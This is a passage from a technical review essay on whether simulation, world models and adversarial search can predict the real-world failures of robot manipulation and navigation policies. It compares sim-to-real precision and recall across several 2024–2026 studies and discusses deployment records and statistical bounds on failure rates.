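*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) tested seven VLA models on 68 simulated pick-and-place scenes, 20 of them with standard objects, lighting and positions. Versions of the paper report very different results. In one version, the open model Octo-Small succeeded in 30.9% of the scenes and a scripted controller in 94%. In a later version, all seven models, including Octo-Small, failed in every scene, while the controller succeeded in every scene.

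The later version includes a GR00T N1.6 policy that had succeeded in 97.65% of LIBERO episodes. In the 68 new scenes, it missed the object every time. Kim attributes this to differences in rendering, physics and objects between the two simulators, and argues that a high benchmark score doesn't show that a policy is ready for industrial use. That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment had no hardware trials, so it can't show which simulator was closer to reality.

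The failures may also come from how the models were connected to the simulator. The scripted controller's success shows that the arm can do the tasks, but it doesn't test the parts that only the learned models use, such as the scaling of their movement commands. Kim suspects a scaling mismatch in one model, SmolVLA, which collided with something in 66 of the 68 scenes. The conflicting results for Octo-Small also suggest that the set-up may have mattered more than the difficulty of the scenes.

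A failure in an adversarial scene, such as one with poor lighting or a slippery object, is informative only if the same policy succeeds in the same simulator without that difficulty. Testers should therefore run the ordinary scenes first and stop if the success rate is far below what the policy achieves elsewhere.

The main experiment in *ROBOGATE* avoids this problem by using scripted controllers, which succeeded in 17,149 of 30,000 runs. From the runs with one arm, Kim derives a formula for the friction at which the arm has an even chance of moving an object of mass *m* kilograms:

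*μ* = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*)

The formula gives 0.43 for a 100-gram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object, although the paper states 0.62 for the latter. Even with the arithmetic corrected, the formula describes where a controller fails in one physics engine, and nobody has checked that boundary with real objects.

### Real failures that simulation misses

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five systems in a simulated copy of a table and on a real SO-101, a 3D-printed arm with parts that cost about $120 to $150. Four of the systems are VLAs trained in simulation. In the fifth, the language model GPT-6.1 Sol writes code to control the arm and uses one of those VLAs, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping. Each system attempted each of 45 object layouts once in simulation and once on hardware. To match the two versions of each layout, the operator placed the real objects over outlines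 projected into the overhead camera's view.

All five systems did better in simulation than on physical robots, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The table shows the number of failures in each setting. Its last column gives the highest possible recall, which is the number of simulated failures divided by the number of real ones.

| System | Failures in simulation (of 45) | Failures on hardware (of 45) | Highest possible recall |
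|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 7 | 16 | 44% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 15 | 21 | 71% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 20 | 34 | 59% |
| π0.5 | 23 | 37 | 62% |
| MolmoAct2 | 34 | 38 | 89% |

The systems failed in simulation in 99 of the 225 pairs, and 89 of those failures recurred on hardware. That is a precision of 90%, compared with a hardware failure rate of 65% across all pairs. In another 57 pairs, the systems failed only on hardware, so recall was 61% (89 of 146 hardware failures).

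Chance alone can't explain this pattern. Even with a perfect simulator, a policy that succeeds half the time in some layout will often succeed in one run and fail in another, but those disagreements should split about evenly. Hickok identifies some physical causes. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm often knocked it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all 9 simulated attempts but in only 3 of 9 real ones. Many of the larger objects were also 10% to 30% smaller in simulation than in reality, which would make them easier to grasp and place.

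Simulation may miss a larger share of real failures for stronger policies. The strongest system failed only 7 times in simulation, so at least 9 of its 16 real failures had no simulated counterpart. For MolmoAct2, which failed in nearly every scene, simulation could have shown up to 34 of 38 real failures. Five systems are too few to establish a trend, but there is a plausible explanation for one. As developers fix the failures they can see in simulation, failures that depend on a bin's weight or an object's true size make up more of those that remain.

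Simulation isn't always the easier setting. In SimFoundry's dish task, for example, all of π0's simulated failures were false.

### The rover's 120 comparisons

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) calculated precision and recall for failures found by an adversarial search. They tested a small wheeled rover that uses one camera and a neural network to follow a taped track. The search placed up to ten small circles of noise in the camera image to change the steering as much as possible while altering few pixels.

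The real rover ran once with each of 60 selected noise patterns, half of which had sent the simulated rover off the track. Each pattern also had two simulated runs, which gives 120 comparisons between a simulated run and a real one.

| | Left the track on hardware | Stayed on the track on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track in simulation | 58 (true positives) | 3 (false positives) |
| Stayed on the track in simulation | 28 (false negatives) | 31 (true negatives) |

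The rover left the real track in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulated run had failed (precision 0.95), and these made up 58 of its 86 real failures (recall 0.67). Sohail and colleagues conclude that simulation is useful for choosing which patterns to try on the robot but can't show that a pattern is safe. The second point is well supported, because the rover also left the real track in 28 of the 59 comparisons where the simulated run had gone well.

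The precision is less impressive given that random labels would have reached about 0.72, because the real rover failed in 86 of the 120 comparisons. Those comparisons also come from only 60 real runs, each counted twice. A single run can't show whether a pattern always causes a failure or does so only half the time.

The recall of 0.67 depends on how the researchers chose the sample, so it doesn't apply to every test. They took equal numbers of simulated failures and successes, whereas 70% of the patterns from a typical search caused failures in simulation. With that mix and the same transfer rates, recall would have been about 0.82. If only a tenth of the simulated runs had failed, it would have been about 0.18, because most of the real failures would have come from the large group that succeeded in simulation. That group would probably contain fewer real failures if the scenes were ordinary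 rather than deliberately difficult.

The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was a U with tighter turns, which gave the rover less room to recover. This difference, rather than poor simulation, may explain some of the 28 missed failures. Among the patterns that caused failures in both settings, those that acted sooner in simulation also tended to act sooner on the physical rover (correlation 0.62).

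The adversarial element was also unusually easy to transfer. The patterns are changes to pixels, so software presumably added them to the camera image on the real rover too. The network would then have received nearly the same noise in both settings. A mug balanced on a bottle is harder to transfer because its weight, friction and appearance all have to be right.

### Success rates agree but safety violations don't

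*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured success and safety separately on 200 simulated household tasks. Each task has rules, such as never knocking anything over or closing a jar before lifting it, and a program checks them at every step. The fine-tuned policies broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful runs.

To compare simulation with hardware, the team had three policies retrieve objects from clutter or open a drawer, both in the original scenes and in altered ones where the target had a new colour or the objects had moved. They ran each of the twelve combinations of policy and scene type 30 times in simulation and 30 times on real robots. Across the twelve, the simulated and real rates correlated at 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for completing the task safely, and 0.09 for breaking a safety rule.

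The same kinds of violation recurred on the physical robot. For example, GR00T N1.6 knocked over an object before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm. The simulated runs showed that this could happen on the real arm, but not how often.

With only twelve points, the correlation of 0.09 for violation rates is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.6, while the range for task success is about 0.7 to 0.97. Both ranges are calculated as if the points were independent, although they come from only three policies. Even so, it is fairly safe to say that violation rates agreed much less closely between simulation and physical robots than success rates did.

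Part of the gap may come from how the team measured violations. A program applied the rules in simulation, but a person judged each run on hardware. The real scenes also matched the simulated ones only approximately. Violation rates may also have varied too little to produce a strong correlation. In the main simulated tests, no policy broke a rule in the original clutter scenes. If the same was true in the matched scenes, several of the twelve simulated rates were zero.

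Violation rates are also sensitive to how often the arm touches anything. Peng and colleagues write the rate as

violation rate = share of runs with contact × share of those runs with a violation

Before fine-tuning, π0.5 touched a relevant object in 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those, for an overall rate of about 22%. After fine-tuning, it touched one in 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, for an overall rate of about 18%. The policy became much safer in runs where it touched a relevant object, but the overall rate fell only slightly because those runs became about twice as common.

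Violation rates could differ between simulation and hardware just because the robot makes contact more often in one than in the other. Suppose an arm breaks a rule in a quarter of the runs in which it touches something, in both settings. If it makes contact in 80% of simulated runs but only 50% of real ones, the violation rates are 20% and 12.5%. A team could check for this by reporting both the contact rate and the violation rate among runs with contact.

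### Failures in learned world models

Some testers use a learned world model in place of a physics simulator, as Choromanski and colleagues did with Veo. *WorldFailBench* tests whether such models reproduce the way a policy fails. It runs the same policies in seven world models and in RoboTwin, and compares the reason for each failure, the stage of the task where it occurred, and the scene changes that turned success into failure. The main results use RoboTwin as the reference, so they measure how well a world model copies a conventional simulator and leave out any further difference between RoboTwin and a physical robot.

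To identify why attempts failed, the researchers separated planning failures, such as reaching for the wrong object, from failed attempts at the right action. The rates of these failures in the world models differed from those in RoboTwin by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, compared with about 6 points between two sets of runs in RoboTwin itself.

Agreement was even weaker on the stage at which a policy failed. DW05, the best model for comparing policies, had a correlation with RoboTwin of 0.60 on success rates but only 0.05 on failure stages. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of RoboTwin runs. In DreamDojo, a world model, that figure was 6%, and far more failures occurred while placing the block. A team that relied on DreamDojo would have collected training examples for the wrong movement.

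To test whether the models could predict sharp drops in success, the researchers chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success rate in RoboTwin fell by at least 30 percentage points. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees lowered success from 100% to 0%. Only two of the seven models predicted any decline, and both predicted a drop of just 20 points. Across all pairs and models, 95.2% of predictions understated the change.

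That percentage is partly a result of the researchers picking pairs with large drops, since even a model with random errors would understate most of them. A fairer test is whether a model correctly predicts which scene in a pair is harder. For changes in orientation, even the best model was right only 59% of the time, whereas repeated runs in RoboTwin were right 95% of the time. A search for failures in one of these world models would therefore often miss small changes that cause large drops.

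### A kind of failure, a ranking or a rate

A simulated failure is most useful as evidence that a policy can make a certain kind of mistake. Hickok compared two versions of GR00T N1.6, one trained and tested only on hardware and the other only in simulation, on 906 matched episodes. With familiar objects, most failures in the three spatial tasks came from imprecise placement, both on hardware (69%) and in simulation (62%). With unfamiliar types of object, most came from failed grasps or choosing the wrong object (74% on hardware and 93% in simulation).

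This agreement held for groups of scenes but was weak for single ones. When the simulated and physical runs of the same episode both failed, the type of failure matched only 47% of the time. Some mismatch was inevitable because the object positions and training data differed between the two settings. A team can still infer from such results that its policy has trouble grasping unfamiliar objects, but not that it will drop a particular bottle. The team first has to rule out errors in the physics engine and the success check, since a failure such as a can flying out of a basket at 22 metres per second isn't caused by the policy.

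Simulated rankings of policies are also fairly reliable when the policies differ a lot. The five systems in the SO-101 test ranked in the same order in simulation and on hardware, which had a 1 in 120 probability by chance. But π0.5 and MolmoAct2 were only one success apart on the real arm, so their order could easily have been reversed. Rankings by safety are less reliable. In the matched tests by Peng and colleagues, only two of the six clear differences in simulated violation rates also appeared on hardware.

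A simulated failure rate is the weakest evidence of the three. The rate on hardware follows from the simulated one by

real failure rate = simulated failure rate × precision / recall

For the rover, this is 0.508 × 0.951 / 0.674, or about 0.72, which matches the real runs. But the team needed those real runs to calculate precision and recall, and the correction may not hold for another policy. In the SO-101 test, the strongest system failed 2.3 times as often on hardware as in simulation, while the weakest failed 1.1 times as often. Ranking failures by *p*(*s*) × *f*(*s*), with *f*(*s*) taken from a simulator, could therefore put them in the wrong order, even if we knew exactly how common each scene is.

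Teams with limited time on a real robot tend to spend it confirming the failures they found in simulation. This measures precision, the share of simulated failures that recur on the robot, but not how many failures the simulation missed. To estimate that, a team also has to test scenes in which the simulated policy succeeded. If it picks 30 of these at random and the real robot succeeds in all 30, it can be 95% confident that the robot fails in fewer than about 10% of such scenes.

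## Whether anyone can predict which failures will occur in deployment

A team that has confirmed its simulated failures on hardware still can't predict which failures will occur in a customer's kitchen, because those depend on the exposure probability, *p*(*s*), as well as the failure probability, *f*(*s*). Researchers can now predict *f*(*s*) moderately well for conditions they name in advance, but very few have published the data needed to estimate *p*(*s*).

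### Predicting failure from edited camera images

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a system that predicts how a change in the surroundings will affect a policy without running the robot there. The paper tests it on two policies that grasp objects on a table. Both had learned from more than 3,000 demonstrations under fixed lighting on a pink surface, and succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions.

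The tester names a condition, such as blue light or a bin at the edge of the table. An image-editing model then adds it to real camera images from the start of ordinary episodes. The model makes four versions of each image, and a VLM picks the best one or discards the image if none shows the requested change. The team used 100 edited images per condition.

RoboART then measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. Before choosing an action, a policy's network turns the image into a long list of numbers, and images that the network treats alike get similar lists. The program compares the list for an edited image *o* with the lists for images from training, and averages the distance to the *k* closest:

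unfamiliarity(*o*) = (1/*k*) × Σ [1 − cos(*φ*(*o*), *φ*(*oᵢ*))]

Here *φ*(*o*) is the policy's list for the image, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Because the policy produces the lists, a change that hardly affects its network gets a low score, even if it looks striking to a person.

Next, the program needs a threshold above which an image counts as an anomaly. It scores a set of ordinary images that the policy didn't train on, and sets the threshold so that the share above it equals the policy's ordinary failure rate. With 65% success, about 35 of every 100 ordinary images score above the threshold. The prediction for a new condition is then

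predicted success = 1 − (share of edited images above the threshold)

If 80 of 100 images with blue light are above the threshold for unusual images, RoboART predicts 20% success in blue light. Nothing guarantees that the 35 most unusual ordinary images come from the episodes that fail, so the method can predict a success rate for each condition but not which episodes will fail.

The team checked the predictions in more than 500 trials on a real arm, with at least 20 per policy in each of twelve conditions. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person standing close by, and a different table height. The predicted and measured success rates differed by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other. The rank correlations between the predicted and actual orders of the conditions were 0.8 and 0.7.

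Chance limits how accurate any prediction could be in this experiment. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate differs from the true one by about 9 percentage points on average. An error of 0.10 is therefore about the smallest the experiment could show, and 0.19 is about twice that. Majumdar and colleagues describe 0.19 as roughly within the noise, which would be fair for a single condition but is generous for an average over twelve.

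The most useful result was RoboART's correct prediction that changing the table's height by a few centimetres would reduce success far more than having a person stand in view. On the real arm, the height change cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. An engineer might have expected the opposite, since the training data included objects in many positions on the table.

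The team also retrained one policy on about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where it was predicted to perform worst. Its success rate rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in those conditions, and to between two and five times in other lighting and table colours that the new data didn't include. The team didn't compare it with a policy retrained on the same amount of data from randomly chosen conditions, so some of the gain may come from more varied data rather than from choosing the right conditions.

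RoboART can't predict the effect of anything the camera doesn't show, such as a heavier mug that looks the same. It evaluates only the first moment of an episode, and its edits for coloured light leave the shadows unchanged. The later system in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* generates whole episodes, so it can also show how a policy fails. For example, a policy told to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl went for a banana instead.

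A more basic limit is that people chose the twelve conditions. RoboART revealed the problem with table height because someone had listed it. It makes no predictions about conditions that nobody names or about how common a condition is. The policy's overall success would drop by about 11 points if a fifth of homes had tables at the troublesome height, but by about half a point if one home in a hundred did.

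### Updating a simulator with a few physical trials

Another way to predict *f*(*s*) is to start from simulation, then run a few physical trials where the simulator is most likely to be wrong. Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* for a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block to a target and for a small race car that follows a curved path.

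They first simulated 900 starting positions for the block, with various levels of noise, and marked those where the policy failed. They then ran ten physical trials from positions that were safe in simulation, choosing ones that were spread out and would make the block travel widely. They fitted a Gaussian process to all these results. This is a statistical model that estimates the risk at an untested point mainly from results nearby. They ran the remaining ten trials one at a time, at points that the model still predicted to be safe and that were far from earlier trials, and refitted the model after each.

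The car had 30 physical trials instead of 20. In both cases, the team tested the final predictions on 20 new physical trials at random settings. The counts below match the published percentages.

| Task | Real failures predicted: simulation alone, with physical trials | Real successes predicted: simulation alone, with physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 1 of 9, 8 of 9 | 10 of 11, 9 of 11 |
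| Driving a race car | 4 of 11, 11 of 11 | 9 of 9, 9 of 9 |

The physical trials revealed problems that the simulations had left out. The block-pushing simulation didn't model how far the real arm could reach. The simulated car didn't slide sideways, so it stayed on the path at speeds where the real car did not.

This is good evidence that a few well-placed trials can recover many missed failures, although a result of 8 out of 9 real failures is compatible with a true rate as low as about 52%. The method runs physical trials only in places that look safe, so it finds missed failures but doesn't check whether the predicted failures are real. That may be why it predicted one fewer success for the block.

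It is also unclear how far the method can scale. Each task had only two variables, either the block's two coordinates or the width and speed of the car's path. Trying every combination of five values per variable takes 25 trials with two variables and almost ten million with ten. A kitchen with thirty objects has far more than ten variables, although many may not affect the policy.

### Guarantees about an average

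Badithela and colleagues, whose correction for simulator bias appeared earlier, are the only ones of these three teams to offer a formal guarantee about performance on real robots. In its simplest form, with "paired" scenes run both in simulation and on hardware, their estimate is

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes

If the simulated average is 0.64 and the real scores in the paired scenes average 0.10 lower than the simulated ones, the estimate is 0.54. The method also gives an interval around the estimate. In the main experiments, at least 90% of these intervals should contain the true average, however few trials the team runs. This guarantee requires randomly drawn scenes and scores with known limits, such as 0 to 1.

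The guarantee covers only the policy's average score. A true average of 0.5 could mean that the robot fails half the time with every object, or that it always fails with half of the objects. Badithela and colleagues themselves call it extremely challenging to predict the outcome of a real trial from a specific starting position.

In practice, their distribution was a set of about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, that stood in for the objects they wanted to cover. The extra simulated objects came from a different library, so the assumption of a single distribution held only approximately. For a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. The method saved more than a quarter of the trials needed to get an equally narrow interval from hardware alone.

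The saving depends on how well simulated scores correlate with real ones. For the VLA π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was about a fifth. When the team restricted π0 to the three starting positions where it did best, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations didn't help. The same may happen with better policies if their few remaining failures depend on details that the simulator gets wrong.

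Some recent predictions of average scores look far more accurate. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a learned world model estimated the success rates of six policies over 90 matched sessions, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. But the model was given each policy's sequence of actions along with the first camera image. If those actions came from the real sessions, as the description suggests, the model was estimating the outcomes of attempts that had already happened, whereas a forecast for a new home would have to be made without such recordings.

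*AnyRank* (2026), which compares policies through repeated trials, describes existing simulators and video world models as only weak predictors of real performance over large and varied sets of starting conditions. In its test with seven policies, the overall correlation between the world model's predictions and real performance was high, but one policy had very different results from the rest, and the world model was little help in ranking the other six.

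All of these results concern how well a policy does its task. Safety may be harder to predict, since violation rates in simulation and on hardware were almost uncorrelated in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

### What deployment records contain

To estimate how often a condition arises, researchers need records from places where robots already work. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, assessed 14 tasks as of February 2026. Companies had deployed robots commercially for several kinds of navigation, such as delivering food and inspecting underwater pipes. Of the five industrial handling tasks, only picking and placing varied items in warehouses had reached full production. None of the six household tasks had reached even a pilot by the review's standards, although one company's robots were folding towels for commercial laundries.

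The best records therefore come from places arranged to suit the robot. Most of the published figures come from the companies involved, and Rivière and Denain collected several. Kahn (2026), in *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*, covers Nomagic, a warehouse robotics company that has deployed a VLA for paying customers. Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* page describes a trial of a humanoid robot in a factory, and IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* gives figures for two other humanoids.

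| Deployment | Exposure | Reported outcome | What the figures leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA's towel folding (Rivière and Denain) | Over 200,000 towels in three months | 99% passed a quality check | How often people stepped in |
| DYNA's napkin folding (Rivière and Denain) | Over 850 napkins in 24 hours | 99.4% success, no interventions | Whether other days would be similar |
| Warehouse picking (Rivière and Denain) | No count | Over 99% success, according to roboticists | The number of picks and failures |
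| Nomagic's VLA (Kahn) | Millions of picks a month across the whole fleet | Interventions caused by the robot roughly halved | The rate before and after |
| Humanoid in a factory (Siemens) | Two weeks on site, 60 moves an hour | Over 90% success | The number of moves and interventions |
| AGIBOT's G2 (IIoT World) | 140 hours | 99.9% success | What counted as a success |
| Agility's Digit (IIoT World) | Over 65,000 hours | None | Failures of any kind |

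These figures don't show which scenes the robots failed in, so nobody could use them to rank kinds of failure. Even the overall rates are hard to compare, because a robot can fail without needing help. DYNA's napkin robot needed no help in 24 hours but folded about five napkins badly. In the Siemens trial, a success rate just above 90% would have meant nearly six failed moves an hour. Nomagic's chief scientist, Markus Wulfmeier, says automation often stops making economic sense if a robot needs a person's help even once an hour.

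A high success rate can also hide many failures. Nomagic says its robots make two million successful picks a month for one customer, the fashion retailer Zalando. A 99.9% success rate at that volume would mean about 2,000 failures a month.

Nomagic says it learned from live operation which situations most often left its robots stuck, and used its VLA for those. Ranking failures by measured frequency requires no prior or realism judge, but it works only after deployment and only for the places the fleet already serves. Wulfmeier still uses simulation but doubts that it can close the remaining reliability gap at a reasonable cost.

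*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) gives details from a Siemens factory that the company figures lack. The researchers adapted the vision-language-action model π0.5 to pick up a transparent bag of accessories and tuck it into a cardboard package. They collected 2,535 episodes of training data, then had the policy empty a bin of 30 bags three times, twice without simplification.

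In those two runs, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product in 65% of the failed episodes. The robot picked up more than one bag in 23%, did not fully insert the bag in 15%, and grasped poorly in 15%. Some episodes had more than one fault.

The paper says that success rates "did not meet expectations" but doesn't give the final rate. The percentages would fit either 13 failures in each run of 30 (57% success) or 26 (13% success). A reader can therefore tell which faults were most common, but not how often each occurred.

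Some of these failures would have been hard to predict. In one, the hook on a network cable caught on the instruction manual and kept the cable from sliding into the package. To predict this, a tester would have had to model how that cable and that manual rub together inside a plastic bag. Zhu and colleagues had the same difficulty with their training data. To teach the policy to recover from mistakes, operators steered the robot into failures by hand. The team warns that these may not match the failures the policy causes.

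Longer deployments could record many more such cases, but companies rarely publish them. Loki Robotics, for example, says it has run cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts for more than six months. Rivière and Denain report that remote operators had to handle many unusual cases, but give no count. Jindal and colleagues noted that there are also few reports of injuries caused by robots.

### What a run without failures proves

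Companies often present a long run without trouble as evidence of reliability. The 3/*n* limit used earlier for scenes that never appeared also applies to failures. If a robot fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent episodes, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a run without failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A team that sees no failures in 3,000 episodes can say only that the robot probably fails less than once in 1,000 episodes. A robot that handles 100 objects a day could fail every ten days and still meet that bound. A single failure in the 3,000 episodes would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

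The same calculation applies to hours of operation if failures occur at a steady rate. DYNA's 24 hours without an intervention are compatible with a true rate of one intervention every eight hours. To show with the same confidence that a robot needs help less than once per month of continuous work, a company would need to run it for about three months without an intervention.

Episodes are often not independent. Suppose the 3,000 clean episodes come from 30 kitchens, with 100 in each, and a feature such as the wrong table height always defeats the policy. The first episode in a kitchen would expose the problem, so the other 99 add almost nothing. The upper bound on the share of kitchens with the feature is therefore about 3/30, which means up to a tenth of kitchens could have it. Testing 3,000 kitchens once each would reveal far more about differences between homes.

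The bound also covers only the conditions in the sample. If nobody boiled a kettle during the 3,000 episodes, the tester learns nothing from them about a kettle standing against a mug, except that this is probably uncommon in those kitchens. Importance sampling could reduce the number of runs, but the tester would have to know *p*(*s*) first.

Strictly, the bound applies only to the policy version that ran the episodes, since retraining can make a policy worse in scenes it used to handle. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a model used to predict a policy's performance may need rechecking against real outcomes whenever the policy changes. A company that updates its robots every month may never collect enough episodes with one version to prove that a failure is rare.

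### Controlling the conditions

A factory can avoid part of the forecasting problem by preventing difficult scenes. Zhu and colleagues installed extra lights and fixtures that held the box and the bin in place, so they didn't have to predict how often the light would change or the box would shift. Kim proposes turning simulated failure data into operating limits. For one arm, the suggested limits are a friction coefficient above 0.49 and objects lighter than 0.94 kilograms. A factory can weigh its parts and fit rubber grips to stay within such limits, but a household is unlikely to weigh the objects its robot handles.

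Kim also suggests tracking the success rate over the last 100 cycles and issuing a warning when it falls by 5%. If that means five percentage points and the robot normally succeeds 95% of the time, chance alone would trigger a warning in about 3% of separate 100-cycle blocks. A failure that happens once in 1,000 cycles would hardly affect the rate, so such a monitor can detect a general decline but not a rare danger.

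Other monitors check each attempt as it happens. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes monitors that check for inconsistent behaviour or a lack of progress and need no examples of failure. They might stop an arm before it drops a mug, even in a scene that nobody predicted. But they don't predict how many mugs a company's robots will drop, which the company needs to know to decide whether to sell the robots.

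### Testing a forecast against deployment

A direct way to test whether anyone can predict deployment failures is to publish a forecast before deployment and compare it with what happens. No team seems to have published such a test for a robot policy. Majumdar and colleagues compared predictions with real trials, but they set up each condition themselves, so the experiment tested *f*(*s*), not *p*(*s*).

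The closest attempt is a proposal in Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, which has no data yet. A team would score a robot system's readiness at the start of a pilot, including how well it fits the site and copes with updates, and then count how often people have to intervene. The analysis would account for operating time, since ten interventions in 1,000 hours is a lower rate than five in 100. If systems with higher scores didn't need less help, the scoring would have to change. This would test whether the score predicts how often people have to intervene, but not whether it predicts which failures will make them do so.

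Testing the second part would require the forecast to list kinds of scene, defined clearly enough for an outsider to sort recordings by them. Each entry would give the predicted exposure, the predicted failure probability and their product. The last entry would be "anything else", with its own predicted number of failures. Without that entry, a forecast could look accurate just by leaving out everything the forecasters hadn't thought of.

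During deployment, the team would review every failure and intervention, along with a random sample of ordinary episodes. The random sample is needed to estimate how often the robot encounters each kind of scene, since eighty failures with a kettle could come from 100 scenes with a kettle or from 10,000.

The earlier mug example shows how the comparison would work over 10,000 episodes. The "observed" columns are invented.

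| Scene | Predicted exposures | Predicted failures | Observed exposures | Observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: handle faces the wall | 200 | 40 | 210 | 38 |
| B: mug balanced on a bottle | 0.01 | about 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| C: kettle against the mug | 5 | 4 | 100 | 80 |
| Anything else | no figure | 20 | no figure | 60 |

The team correctly predicted that the robot would fail in about 80% of scenes with a kettle, but underestimated how often those scenes arise by a factor of twenty. Visiting more kitchens might have improved that estimate, but better simulation wouldn't have. About a third of the 178 failures were of kinds that nobody had listed (last row). Scene B is too rare to test in 10,000 episodes.

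The team should also compare its forecast with a simple alternative, such as ranking failures by how often they occurred in ordinary laboratory trials. If the simple ranking does as well, the adversarial search has added little, even if the forecast predicts most of the failures.

A company will want to repair any serious failure it predicts, and after the repair no one can check whether the prediction was right. The company could leave harmless failures unrepaired, such as a mug left on the counter, and check only those predictions, but the test would then exclude the failures that matter most.

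A company with a large fleet could avoid this by testing forecasts against failures that have already happened. It would give outside testers an old version of its policy and a description of the sites where that version was deployed, but withhold the later logs. The testers would submit a ranked forecast, and the company would compare it with those logs. Ando notes that such logs often contain personal or commercially sensitive information, but for this purpose the company would need to publish only the number of exposures and failures for each kind of scene.
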